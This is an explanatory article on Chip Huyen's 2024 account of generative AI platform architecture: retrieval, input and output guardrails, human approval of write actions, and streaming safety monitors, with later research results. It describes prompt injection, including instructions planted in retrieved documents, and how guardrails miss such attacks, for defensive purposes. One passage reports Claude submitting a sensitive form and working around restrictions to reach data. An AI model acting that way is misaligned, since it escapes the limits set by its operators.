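# Chip Huyen's "Building A Generative AI Platform" (2024): guardrails, routing and gateways

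## The post and the architecture it describes

*Building A Generative AI Platform*, a long blog post that Chip Huyen published in July 2024, describes the software that companies commonly build around a generative AI model before giving customers or employees access to it. Huyen says she worked on machine learning tools at NVIDIA, Snorkel AI and Netflix, founded and sold an AI infrastructure company, and taught machine learning systems at Stanford. Her book *AI Engineering* was the most read title on the platform of its publisher, O'Reilly, in 2025.

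The models are foundation models, large general-purpose AI models that one company trains and many others use. Huyen assumes that most of her readers will not run such a model themselves. Instead, their software will send each request over the internet to the provider's API (application programming interface, the entry point one program offers to another) and receive a response. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

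Huyen based the post on companies' published case studies of their own systems and on what teams told her directly. She took no measurements, and companies have little reason to publish case studies of their failures, so the post is good evidence of what companies were building in mid-2024 but much weaker evidence of how well it worked.

She also limits the scope by leaving out how to evaluate models and applications, how to write prompts (the instructions a model receives), finetuning (training an existing model further on one's own examples), and serving (running a model on one's own machines). She deferred most of this to the book.

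### Five steps from the simplest system

Huyen starts with an application that sends a user's query to the model and returns the response. It doesn't check the query or the response, and it gives the model no information beyond the query. She then adds components in five steps, each addressing a problem with the system so far.

1. **Context.** The model lacks facts that the query calls for, so the application finds them and sends them along.
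2. **Guardrails.** Some requests leak private data or try to subvert the system, and some responses are wrong or offensive. A guardrail is a check around the model that inspects what goes in or comes out and blocks, changes or redirects it.
3. **Router and gateway.** An application with several models needs a way to choose among them (the router), and the organisation needs one controlled way to reach them all (the gateway).
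4. **Caches.** Repeated work costs money and adds latency, the time a user waits for a response. A cache stores results for reuse.
5. **Complex logic and write actions.** Some tasks take several rounds of model output, or require a change to something outside the model, such as sending an email.

Two further parts run through the whole system: monitoring, which she wants in place from the beginning, and orchestration, which connects the components.

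Huyen writes that the order is common but not compulsory, and that a team can skip any component if its system works well without it. This rule matters more than the order because it means a team needs a specific problem to justify each component. To follow it, the team also has to be able to tell whether its system works well, which is why Huyen calls for evaluation at every step, though she doesn't explain how to do it.

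Many teams can't tell very precisely whether they need a component. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, systems in which a model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Fifteen had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of test tasks with expected outputs) and relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. Such a team may learn that it needed a component only after people have used the system without it.

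### Context construction

Huyen's example for the first step is a customer who asks whether Acme's fancy-printer-A300 can print at a certain speed. A model can answer if it is given the printer's specifications. Without them, it has to rely on its training, which may predate the printer, and it may hallucinate (produce a plausible falsehood). Huyen compares supplying this information to feature engineering in older machine learning, where engineers chose and prepared the inputs a model used to make predictions.

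The best-known pattern is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever finds relevant text in an outside source, and a generator (the language model) writes an answer from it. Since a document can run from ten tokens to a million, the application first splits documents into chunks. The maximum chunk size depends on how much text the model accepts at once and how long users will wait.

The retriever can search by words or by meaning. Term-based retrieval fetches documents that contain the query's words, such as "transformer". BM25, a standard formula for ranking the results, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. Embedding-based retrieval uses a separate model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It embeds the query the same way and returns the nearest chunks. An exact search is slow in a large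 collection, so most systems use approximate algorithms, which balance the share of true nearest neighbours they find against speed, index build time and index size.

Huyen recommends starting with term-based retrieval because it is faster and cheaper than embedding-based retrieval and works well without tuning. She calls BM25 and the search engine Elasticsearch "formidable baselines", but says embedding-based retrieval can be improved to outperform term-based retrieval.

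*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the first half of that claim in a controlled experiment. It used 500 questions and the documents of a fictional company, and enlarged the collection in 28 stages from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The questions, the documents that answered them and a set of misleading near-matches stayed the same throughout, and one language model wrote all the answers. BM25 scored 74.7 out of 100 on the smallest collection and 50.5 on the largest, while embedding-based retrieval scored 58.1 and 29.9. BM25 was therefore a formidable baseline, at least on this material. The second half of Huyen's claim is still open, because the main comparison included only one small embedding model, which was not tuned to the collection.

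Keyword search misses paraphrases. If the query contains "refund" and the document uses "money back" instead, BM25 finds no match. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) therefore treats keyword search as a complement to embeddings in practice, and often the safer choice for identifiers, proper names and code snippets.

Hybrid search combines the two methods, and Huyen describes two ways to do it. In the sequential form, a retriever that needs little compute fetches candidates and a more precise one reranks them. For example, a keyword search for "transformer" returns pages about the electrical device, the neural network design and the film, and a vector search then picks the ones that fit the question. In the ensemble form, several retrievers search at once and the system merges their rankings. A popular merging rule, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each document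 1/(k + rank) points from each list and adds them up. With k at 60, a document that comes first in one list and tenth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.031. The rule ignores how strong each match was, so a strong match in first place gets the same points as a weak one.

Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) report in *The Fusion Tax* that by September 2026 most search tools recommended hybrid search by default. They tested it on seven public collections with their main embedding model. The best merging method, a weighted average of the two retrievers' scores, beat embeddings alone on average in every collection. But it ranked relevant documents lower than embeddings alone did on 8 to 21% of queries, depending on the collection.

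How much that loss matters for RAG is less clear. Huyen says exact rank matters less here than in search results, since the model processes everything it receives (though it may make better use of what comes at the beginning and end). Most of the loss that Chauhan and Agarwal measured was of this milder kind, with relevant documents slipping down the list but usually staying in the top ten. They did not test the answers a model would write from the results. They advise measuring both retrievers on one's own documents before merging them, which in effect bases Huyen's skipping rule on measurements.

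Company data is often stored in database tables, which require a different procedure. For example, a manager might ask how many A300 printers the company sold in March.

1. **Text-to-SQL.** A model reads the question and the table schemas (descriptions of what each table holds) and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.
2. **Execution.** The database runs the query and returns a figure.
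3. **Generation.** The model writes a response from the figure and the original question.

If the schemas are too many to fit in the model's context, an extra step before the first predicts which tables the question needs.

Web search is another source. Huyen treats it, along with keyword search, vector search and SQL execution, as an action, meaning a function that the model can call. She calls any workflow that includes such outside actions "agentic". These actions only read data. Actions that change something carry more risk, and she leaves them until the fifth step.

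Leaving the search to a model can be expensive. In June 2026, on the SuperDataScience podcast episode *What's Left to Build When Software Is Free (with Chip Huyen)*, Huyen called web search "painfully expensive". She had asked agents to research the likely outcomes of prediction markets, and single requests cost her a dollar or two. She found in the search results that the agent had made about a thousand page visits but to only 20 different pages, because its differently worded searches kept returning the same ones.

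Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with an agent that listed, searched and read files one step at a time. On the smallest collection it scored 77.4, slightly above BM25 but within the margin of error, and it used 39 times as many tokens per question. On the full collection its score fell to 30.7. The agent ran on a mid-sized open model, and a stronger one might have scored better as the collection grew. Still, the result favours running a lightweight ranked search first and having the agent work on what it returns.

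The last part of context construction is query rewriting. Suppose a user asks when John Doe last bought something, learns that he bought a hat two weeks ago, and then types "How about Emily Doe?" A retriever that searches only for those words will probably return irrelevant text, because the question depends on the previous one. So a model first rewrites it as "When was the last time Emily Doe bought something from us?", which makes sense on its own. "How about his wife?" is harder because the system has to look up who the wife is. If the database doesn't contain her name, the rewriting model should output that the question can't be resolved instead of making up a name, which would cause the retriever to search for the wrong person.

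### Orchestration

An orchestrator joins the components into one flow. A developer first defines the components (models, data sources, available actions) and then chains them so that the output of one step becomes the input of the next, which Huyen describes as function composition. In her example, the system processes the query, retrieves data, combines the two into a prompt, generates a response and evaluates it. The system returns the response to the user if it is good and otherwise sends the query to a human operator. Huyen advises running independent steps in parallel when speed matters.

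LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack are orchestrators, and Huyen advises starting without one. An orchestrator can hide how a system works, which makes faults harder to find. It may also make API calls the developer doesn't know about. One may be worth adding later, as the system gains more branches and error handling.

Huyen (2025) made this point more sharply in a post that lists "start too complex" among six common pitfalls. Her examples include teams that adopt an agent framework when direct API calls work, agonise over vector databases when keyword search works, or insist on finetuning when prompting works. She often finds typos in frameworks' default prompts. If a framework changes one of these prompts without notice, an application's behaviour can change and its developers may not know why.

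Interviews by Pan and colleagues partly support her reasoning. Of their 20 teams, 17 had built their own systems on direct API calls, 16 used workflows with predefined steps, and 14 used off-the-shelf models without finetuning. The teams wanted flexibility and fewer dependencies, and some had security policies that ruled out certain outside libraries. But in the accompanying survey of deployed systems, 61% of respondents used a framework. The interviewees came partly through the researchers' professional networks and included large technology companies, which can more easily build their own systems. Two teams had started with a framework and left it for custom code, the reverse of the sequence Huyen suggests. Their experience fits her warning about hidden complexity better than her expectation that teams will eventually adopt an orchestrator. The interviews and survey date from April to November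 2025, and agents have changed a good deal since.

### What came before and after

The layout predates Huyen's post. In April 2023, Lu, Zhu and colleagues at Data61, a research arm of Australia's national science agency, published the first version of *Towards Responsible AI in the Era of ChatGPT*, which proposed a reference architecture, a template for designing systems around foundation models. A revision that December put guardrails at three points: before the model, where they reject out-of-scope prompts and strip personal data; between the steps of a task; and after the model, where they check the output. Huyen added a practitioner's account of the order in which companies build the parts and what each part costs them.

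Huyen's book *AI Engineering* (2024) followed in December. Its tenth chapter again begins with the simplest architecture and adds to it gradually. The five steps are the same, except that the last is now "Add Agent Patterns". The new material covers user feedback, which Huyen values both as data for improving models and as a guide to the product. Users can give feedback more easily in conversation, but it is harder to interpret. *AI Engineering Architecture and User Feedback* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025), a reader's notes on the chapter, lists explicit signals such as a thumbs-down and implicit ones such as cutting a response short or asking for another. It also notes that feedback is biased because unhappy users are more likely to give it.

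In the June 2026 interview, Huyen still argued for starting simple, though not for a fixed sequence of techniques. She said teams should find where the system fails and apply the simplest fix for that failure. A team that begins with many components can't tell which one is at fault. Even prompts become hard to manage. Hers had grown to thousands of tokens, and a model she asked to analyse one found contradictory instructions in it.

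She also gave a reason that had less force in 2024. She said that a markedly better model now arrives every two or three months, making many techniques for handling older models' weaknesses "no longer relevant". She has stopped finetuning models herself. Lu and colleagues similarly predicted in 2023 that foundation models would eventually absorb most of the components around them. Some parts of Huyen's first step are more likely to become unnecessary than others. A model that can read the whole conversation and write its own search query may need no separate rewriting step, but no model can report what Emily Doe bought last week unless something looks it up.

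## Guardrails on requests and on actions

Input guardrails check a request before the model sees it, and Huyen assigns them two risks. The first is leaking private data to an outside provider. For example, looking up what Emily Doe bought last week puts her data into a prompt, which most of the systems Huyen has in mind then send to another company. The second is a prompt that makes the system misbehave.

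### Private data sent to a provider

Huyen's example of a leak is Samsung, whose Device Solution division found three cases in April 2023 of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT, as Jo reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (2023). One engineer had uploaded source code to check it for errors, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Huyen notes that it is unclear how anyone used the information against Samsung. At the start of May, the company restricted such tools. The Japan Times (2023) reported from a memo to staff that Samsung worried that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve or delete and might be shown to other users.

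Samsung said the ban would last until it had a secure way to use generative AI. Huyen suggests a less drastic measure, a tool that scans each request for sensitive data. The company has to specify what counts as sensitive. Common choices are ID numbers, phone numbers, bank accounts, human faces, and words associated with the company's secrets. When the tool finds something, the system can block the whole request or mask the sensitive part.

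Suppose a customer writes "Please call me on 555-0142 when my A300 ships." Masking would work like this:

1. A detector on the company's own machines finds a string that looks like a phone number.
2. The system replaces the number with the placeholder [PHONE NUMBER] and records the pair in a reversible dictionary, which stays inside the company.
3. The provider's model receives "Please call me on [PHONE NUMBER] when my A300 ships" and writes back "We'll call [PHONE NUMBER] as soon as it ships."
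4. The system looks up the placeholder in the dictionary and puts the number back, so the customer reads an ordinary reply.

Masking works here because the model doesn't need the digits. If the customer had asked which country the number belongs to, the model couldn't have answered. The Samsung engineer's request is an extreme case because a model can't check source code that the system has masked. A company can only send the code, block it, or run its own model.

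Detection also has gaps, and Huyen says there is no airtight way to prevent leaks to outside providers. A detector can recognise a phone number by its form, but it may miss a description such as "the manager in Leeds who was off sick in March", which may identify someone without a name or number. It may also miss a mention of an unannounced merger, which has no standard form. It can also mask an order number by mistake because it looks like a phone number.

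The detector has to scan the assembled prompt, because scanning only what the customer typed would miss anything the application adds from the company's databases before calling the model. Huyen suggests saving time by removing personal data while another component decides where to send the request. That is safe only if the other component also runs inside the company, since otherwise the unmasked text leaves the company.

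### Hostile and off-topic requests

Jailbreaking means getting a model to say or do things that its developers have tried to rule out. In prompt injection, an attacker manipulates the text that goes into a model to change its behaviour. Huyen compares prompt injection to social engineering, which tricks people into giving up passwords or access. The two terms overlap, and she uses "jailbreaking" for most of what an input guardrail should stop. The attacker may be the user, or may be someone who planted instructions in a web page or document that the system later retrieves, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A check on the user's message can't catch this kind of attack, because the user has asked for nothing wrong.

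If a customer support chatbot has no tools, the likely damage is embarrassment from a political statement made under the company's name and logo. If it can run database queries, a user might get it to corrupt the company's data. Huyen's first defence against this is to have a person approve any SQL query that inserts, deletes or updates data. Her other defences are meant to recognise bad requests.

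The simplest guardrail is a filter that rejects any request containing a listed phrase, and "immigration" is one of Huyen's examples. If a customer asks whether the A300 printer can print photos at the size that immigration forms require, the filter blocks the question even though it is only about a printer. The filter also passes "Should the government let fewer foreigners in?", which is political but doesn't contain the word. These are a guardrail's two possible errors, a false block and a false pass. Adding phrases to the list reduces false passes but increases false blocks.

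A topic classifier, a model that reads the whole request and decides whether it falls under a restricted topic, would probably get both questions right. The application may already have something similar in its intent classifier, a small model that predicts what a user is trying to do and can also recognise out-of-scope requests. If someone asks the chatbot how it would vote, the system sends a stock reply and saves the cost of calling the main model. The system can also ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. In Huyen's example, a customer types only "Freezing", and may want to freeze an account or talk about the weather.

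When harmful prompts are rare, she also suggests anomaly detection, which flags requests that look unusual. But it can flag an honest customer with a strange problem and miss an attacker who writes like an ordinary customer.

### Uber's allowlist

Uber has put a more developed out-of-scope filter into production. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter, which checks each request a customer-facing agent receives, and each final response it gives, against a written statement of the agent's purpose. For example, a ride-booking assistant should refuse to give medical advice even when the question is harmless.

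The written account can be an allowlist of the kinds of request the agent should handle, a blocklist of the kinds it should refuse, or both. A language model drafts the allowlist by reading the agent's code, prompts and tools and inferring what the agent supports. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, checking real requests without blocking them, and the team adds legitimate requests missing from the draft.

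The Uber team considered four designs for the classifier. Comparing a request's embedding with those of stored examples was fastest, but it handled unfamiliar requests badly and needed a separate set of examples for every agent. A finetuned model worked well for agents it had been trained on but less well for new ones. A hybrid that used embeddings for clear cases and a language model for the rest was accurate but required maintaining two systems. The team chose a language model that reads the request together with the lists, because it was about as accurate as the hybrid and one model can serve every agent.

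Uber runs this model on its own machines because calls to outside providers didn't reliably meet Uber's 100-millisecond limit. Meeting that limit meant accepting weaker security. In tests on one agent, the chosen model approved 99 to 100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of a set of hostile ones. Another model approved 96 to 99% of the legitimate requests and only 7% of the hostile ones, but took a median of 150 milliseconds. The smallest model was fast enough but approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests, too few to be useful to customers.

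Pal and colleagues then tried different instructions for the chosen model, using messages for four imaginary agents that handled office work, Slack, banking and travel. The table gives false passes as a share of the messages the guardrail should have blocked, and false blocks as a share of the legitimate messages.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages caught | False passes | False blocks |
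|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| First allowlist | 93.2% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The classifier caught 92.6% of open attacks, even with only a general description. It was much less reliable on sensible requests sent to the wrong agent, such as a flight booking sent to the banking assistant. A blocklist is little help with these because nobody can list every request that a banking assistant shouldn't handle.

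The test favors the allowlist, however, because most of the messages are synthetic and the researchers based their labels on the same allowlist they gave the classifier. The classifier in the first row had to guess the rules from a general description. The improvement is good evidence that writing down an agent's scope helps a classifier enforce it. It is weaker evidence of what happens when customers want something reasonable that nobody thought to list. Uber's production figures are better evidence on that point. Pal and colleagues report false blocks below 1% and false passes below 2% across various agents.

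Some requests have no obviously correct label, such as a customer's valid booking request with an off-topic question added. Uber's guardrail blocked 92.2% of these mixed messages. Counting them as legitimate raises the false-block rate from 3.6% to 17.1%, so a company has to decide whether to allow such messages before it can say how accurate its guardrail is.

The guardrail is also quick. The median model call took about 19 to 25 milliseconds on a single processor, depending on load and excluding network time. The classifier outputs one token to allow or block, and about 93% of its input is fixed text that the system processes once and reuses. Each customer exchange needs two calls, one for the request and one for the response.

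### What a false block costs

About half the messages in Uber's test deserved blocking. The share is likely to be far smaller in a real support channel, which would change the mix of errors considerably.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are bad, and a guardrail catches 95% of bad requests and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones. It blocks 95 bad requests and 198 good ones, so about two-thirds of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because this guardrail is right 98% of the time, while one that blocked nothing would be right 99% of the time.

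The same calculation works for Uber's test results. With the refined allowlist alone, the guardrail would stop about 95 of the 100 bad requests and 356 good ones. Adding the blocklist would raise these totals to about 98 and 812, stopping about three more bad requests but also turning away roughly 450 more customers with legitimate questions.

Pal and colleagues conclude that the blocklist isn't a useful addition to the allowlist. That is probably right for a shop's help desk, where a bad request that gets through produces an embarrassing screenshot. It's less clear for an agent that can transfer money, since one of those three requests might empty an account. Despite the test result, Uber itself keeps a central blocklist of known attack patterns that all its agents use. To choose between these settings, a company needs to know not only the error rates but also roughly how common bad requests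 are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Write actions and human approval

A false pass becomes much more harmful in the last of Huyen's five steps, when the model gains write actions, which change something outside the model. Huyen describes how these actions could automate a company's whole process for winning new customers, from finding contacts and sending the first email to reading replies and entering orders in a database.

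She also finds the prospect frightening. A company shouldn't give an intern the authority to delete its production database (the live one the business depends on), she writes, and it shouldn't let an unreliable AI system start bank transfers. The comparison is about permissions. A sensible company denies every intern the power to make a terrible mistake instead of trying to predict which ones would make it.

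Requiring human approval for SQL queries is more robust than filtering requests. A filter has to detect hostile requests however they are worded, whereas an approval rule can depend only on what the query would do to the database. The rule therefore also covers honest requests that the model misunderstands and instructions hidden in retrieved documents.

A text-to-SQL system can apply the rule between writing a query and executing it. Huyen treats these as separate actions in a January 2025 post on agents, adapted from her book. The model's query is only text until the system executes it, so ordinary software can inspect it first. A query that only reads data goes ahead, while one that would change data waits for a person.

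The lesson from Uber's lists applies here too. A rule that looked only for the commands INSERT, DELETE and UPDATE would miss DROP, which removes an entire table. It is safer to list the queries that may run without approval and require approval for everything else. A company can go further by giving the model a database account without write permission.

Huyen acknowledges that requiring human approval for write actions can slow the system down. A person who has to approve hundreds of routine changes a day may also stop reading them carefully, and then the rule protects very little. Approval of write actions also doesn't cover reading. Huyen says many companies fear that an attacker could trick a system into revealing private information from an internal database, which requires no write action. Limiting which records the model can read is a better protection against that.

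Huyen hopes that security will one day be good enough for people to trust autonomous AI systems, just as they can come to trust a machine to take them into space. She also points out that people fail too. The space travel analogy is weaker than it looks, because engineers can test a spacecraft against heat, vibration and failing parts, and these hazards don't adapt to the tests. An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers, some of whom will look for weaknesses the tests missed.

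### Checks between the request and the response

Huyen places guardrails on the input and on the output. Her approval rule fits neither position very well. She discusses it under input guardrails, but it applies after the model has read the request and written a query. This hardly matters for a single query, but an agent may take twenty actions between the request and the final response, and her scheme has no obvious place to check them.

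Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had already addressed this in *Building the Future of Responsible AI*, which adapted their work on reference architectures to agents. The November 2023 version has guardrails on inputs and outputs, a verifier (a person or an AI system) that can also check intermediate results, and a recorder that logs each component's inputs and outputs. An April 2024 revision divides the guardrails into those for inputs, outputs, retrieval, execution and intermediate steps.

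A refund request shows what the extra guardrail positions add. The input guardrail removes personal data from the customer's message. The retrieval guardrail inspects the retrieved documents, which may contain planted instructions. After the agent works out a refund, an intermediate guardrail can check the result before the agent relies on it. When the agent tries to issue the refund, the execution guardrail compares the action with lists of permitted and forbidden ones. The output guardrail checks only the final message to the customer, so it may run too late to stop the refund.

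This is a design with little evidence behind it. Lu and colleagues evaluated the 2023 version by matching its components to parts of two existing agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. In MetaGPT, they matched the guardrails to the constraints written into each agent's role, and found no match for the recorder. This shows that the design can describe real agents, but it doesn't measure whether the guardrails stop anything.

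Uber's guardrail checks the user's request and the final reply, but not the actions in between. Pal and colleagues leave checking tool calls before execution to future work. They assume an attacker can only send messages to the agent, and they exclude instructions planted in retrieved documents. If such an instruction led an agent to make a payment and then write a polite, on-topic reply, nothing in the reply would trigger the output check.

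An agent can also do something harmful that no attacker asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions to reach data. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. An input guardrail is a poor defence against such failures because the request may be acceptable, but an execution guardrail can hold the form back until someone has reviewed it.

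## Guardrails on responses

Output guardrails check the model's response before it reaches the user. In Huyen's account, they measure the quality of each response and apply a policy for each kind of failure. The policy matters as much as the measurement, because detecting a bad response helps only if the system then acts on it, such as by trying again or bringing in a person.

### Seven kinds of failure

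Huyen lists seven kinds of failure for teams to catch. The table illustrates them with a printer company's chatbot. JSON, in the second row, is a text format that programs use to exchange data.

| Failure | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The model returns nothing | Look for any text at all |
| Malformed | A JSON record lacks its closing bracket | A validator for the format |
| Toxic | A racist or sexist remark | A toxicity detector |
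| Factually wrong | A print speed that the A300 can't reach | A hallucination detector |
| Leaking | Another customer's phone number | The same detectors as for requests |
| Damaging to the brand | A false statement about a competitor | Keyword monitoring, then blocking, human review or a model that classifies the sentiment |
| Generally bad | Setup instructions that omit a step | An AI judge, a model that scores another model's output |

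Some of these failures are easier to prevent than to detect. Constrained sampling tools restrict the model to tokens that keep the JSON valid. For leaks, Huyen also mostly advises prevention, by not training a model on sensitive data and not letting it retrieve any. A leak detector is a backup for leaks that still occur. If the system masks private data in requests, the detector should run before the system restores that data in the response. Otherwise, it will flag a customer's own phone number as a leak.

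"Building A Generative AI Platform" applies the same process to formatting errors, such as a missing bracket, and toxic responses, such as a racist remark. A check flags the response, and a policy determines what happens next. This is useful for safety work because a team can make an engineer responsible for toxicity, measure the detector's error rate, and test the detector before release like any other component.

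A validator can establish for certain that a bracket is missing, but people may disagree about whether a remark is racist. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by a guardrail for harmful responses. They attributed 19.4% at least partly to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to disagreements about policy.

Formatting errors and insults also have different consequences. Suppose each occurs in one response in 10,000. When a bracket is broken, a program fails and tries again, but a chatbot that sends customers 50,000 responses a day insults five people a day. A retry can also hide the problem from the company, because the customer gets a clean second response and nobody learns about the insult unless the system logs the first one.

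### Wrong facts

In 2024 Huyen called hallucination detection an active area of research. She pointed to SelfCheckGPT, which samples several responses to the same question and looks for contradictions, and SAFE, which splits a response into separate facts and searches the web for each. Both need extra model calls, and SelfCheckGPT can miss an error that the model makes every time. She also recommended reducing hallucinations by giving the model enough context and prompting it to reason in steps.

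Some leading models still guess often when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in October, so later rates aren't directly comparable with these.

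These rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly, though they are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50%. It answers 20 of the remaining 40 questions wrongly and declines the other 20. A model that answers only 30 correctly and has a rate of 30% gives 21 wrong answers, even though its rate is much lower.

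OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra were far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same afternoon, 2%. These rates are so far from 51% that they can't be measuring the same thing. None of the three figures predicts how often a support chatbot will get a printer's speed wrong when the specifications are in its prompt, so a team has to measure that on its own questions.

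A low guessing rate makes it easier for a guardrail to catch questions the model can't answer. If the response is "I don't know", the system can recognise this and hand the question to a person, whereas a wrong guess looks just like a correct answer.

### AI judges and human reviewers

Huyen describes AI judges as a popular way to detect generally bad responses. The judge can be a general-purpose model or a smaller one trained to output a score. In her January 2025 post, she warns against relying on judges alone. A judge may score the same response differently on different occasions, and its quality depends on the underlying model, the prompt and the task. A poor judge can therefore mislead a team about its whole application.

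It is also hard to choose what to score. When LinkedIn built a chatbot to assess whether people were suited to a job, it found that "You're a terrible fit" could be correct but useless, because users wanted to know what they lacked and how to acquire it. A judge that scored only correctness would have passed that response.

Huyen says the teams with the best products she has seen all have human experts evaluate 30 to 1,000 of the application's outputs every day. The teams can then compare the experts' scores with the AI judge's. If the experts' scores fall while the judge's rise, the judge probably needs attention. Reading outputs also shows the team how people use the product and can reveal changes in their behaviour that automated analysis misses, such as reactions to current events.

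If one response in 20 is bad, a random daily sample of 30 will contain no bad responses on about one day in five. If one in 1,000 is bad, a team reading 30 a day will see one about once a month, while a team reading 1,000 will average one a day. Thirty examples are enough to notice that a judge has gone badly wrong, but finding rare and serious failures requires a different sample, perhaps one drawn from customer complaints or from responses that a guardrail flagged.

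Huyen bases her advice to use human reviewers on her experience with successful teams, which may also have more money for reviewers than other teams do. The advice is still sound, because a team can't otherwise learn whether its AI judge agrees with people.

### Retries and handover

The simplest way to handle a failed response is to retry the request. Models are probabilistic, so the same request may produce a good response the second time. Huyen recommends retrying after empty or malformed responses, and suggests sending two calls at once when the extra wait matters.

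As an illustration, suppose that 10% of calls fail, that each failure is independent of the others, and that the system always detects it.

| Policy | Average calls per request | Wait | Requests that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | One call | 10% |
| One retry after a failure | 1.1 | One call for 90% of requests, two for 10% | 1% |
| Two calls at once | 2 | About one call | 1% |

Huyen writes that one retry means twice the number of API calls. That is true for a request that fails, but if only a tenth of requests fail, the average number of calls rises by a tenth. Making two calls in parallel doubles the cost of every request, but shortens the wait when one response fails. This makes sense for a voice assistant, where a pause is awkward, but probably not for a program that writes reports overnight. If both responses are good, the system can also pick the better one, provided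 it can tell which that is.

Failures often share a cause. If the retrieved specifications are for the wrong printer, a second answer will probably be wrong too. If the provider is having an outage, both calls fail, and falling back to another provider's model is more useful. Suppose 6% of requests fail every time for reasons like these, and chance failures bring the total to 10%. One retry then leaves about 6% failing, rather than the 1% expected if all failures were independent. Huyen mentions a team that had 10% of its API calls time out, and such timeouts may come in clusters.

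Retries also give a bad response more chances to get past the check. If a model always answers a question wrongly and the guardrail independently misses one wrong answer in 20, the user has a 5% chance of seeing a wrong answer with one attempt and about a 14% chance with up to three. Retries are therefore safest where the check is exact, such as a check for a missing bracket. For a factual or toxic failure, it may be better to stop after one attempt and send a stock reply or bring in a person.

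Huyen gives several rules for handing a conversation to a human operator. Some teams transfer it when the customer uses certain phrases, and some train a model to decide. One team transfers customers when a sentiment model detects that they are getting angry, and another transfers them after a set number of turns to keep them from getting stuck in a loop. The last two rules apply once a conversation has already gone badly, so they wouldn't help a customer who politely accepts a confident wrong answer.

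### Latency and streaming

Guardrails take time to run, and some teams told Huyen they had skipped them because latency mattered more. She says, without giving numbers, that these teams were a minority and that most found the added risk worse than the delay. Teams have less reason to skip a short classification like Uber's, which takes roughly 20 milliseconds, than an AI judge that has to read a whole response and write out its reasons.

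Guardrails are harder to apply when the system streams its responses. Without streaming, a guardrail can check the whole response before the user sees it. With streaming, the user sees each token as the model produces it. Huyen warns that partial responses are hard to evaluate, so unsafe text may reach the user before a guardrail can stop it.

Later work confirms that guardrails built to read complete responses are less accurate on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on complete responses and then applied it to unfinished ones. Its F1 score, which is high only when a classifier catches most harmful responses and raises few false alarms, fell from 92.8 to 78.6 out of 100, largely because the classifier flagged more than a third of the harmless responses.

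They then trained a monitor of the same size with labels on individual tokens, and it scored 97.5 on unfinished responses. On average, it detected a harmful response after the first 18%. The operator sets how many harmful tokens the monitor must count before it stops the stream. A higher number means fewer false alarms but more misses, and lets the user read more of a harmful response.

The result didn't carry over well to other material. In *PGuard* (2026), a team at Alibaba ran the same monitor on eight test sets, and its F1 averaged 78.2. It scored 97.3 on the dataset that Li and colleagues had built, and only 59.0 on responses to questions that sound dangerous but mostly aren't.

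A system can also hold back each sentence until a guardrail has checked it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs this check while the main model writes the next sentence, so the user waits for the first sentence and its check but has little delay after that. The guardrail caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. This method removes the specific danger Huyen describes, since no unchecked text reaches the screen. However, the guardrail can still pass a harmful sentence and detect the problem only at the next one.

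The check can be exact for fixed patterns. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a filter that blocks a response once it contains both patterns in a listed pair, such as an unannounced printer's name and the word "launch". The filter checks each piece of text before release and withholds the one that completes the pair. In 101,653 test cases, it made the same decisions as a program that reread the whole response each time. But the user has already seen the earlier pieces, and the filter misses paraphrases, so Frost offers it as a backstop to guardrails that can recognise meaning.

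### HaloGuard 2.0

HaloGuard 2.0, which Lenin and colleagues released in November 2026, is a guardrail of that broader kind. It reads the user's request, then at each new token calculates the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It signals a stop when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70.

Suppose the first five tokens score 0.12, 0.81, 0.35, 0.74 and 0.78. The second token is above 0.70, but the third isn't, so the response continues. The stream stops at the fifth token because the fourth and fifth are both above 0.70. If the second token had scored 0.98, the stream would have stopped there. The single-token threshold is for very short harmful answers, and the two-token rule avoids stopping a response because of one moderately high score.

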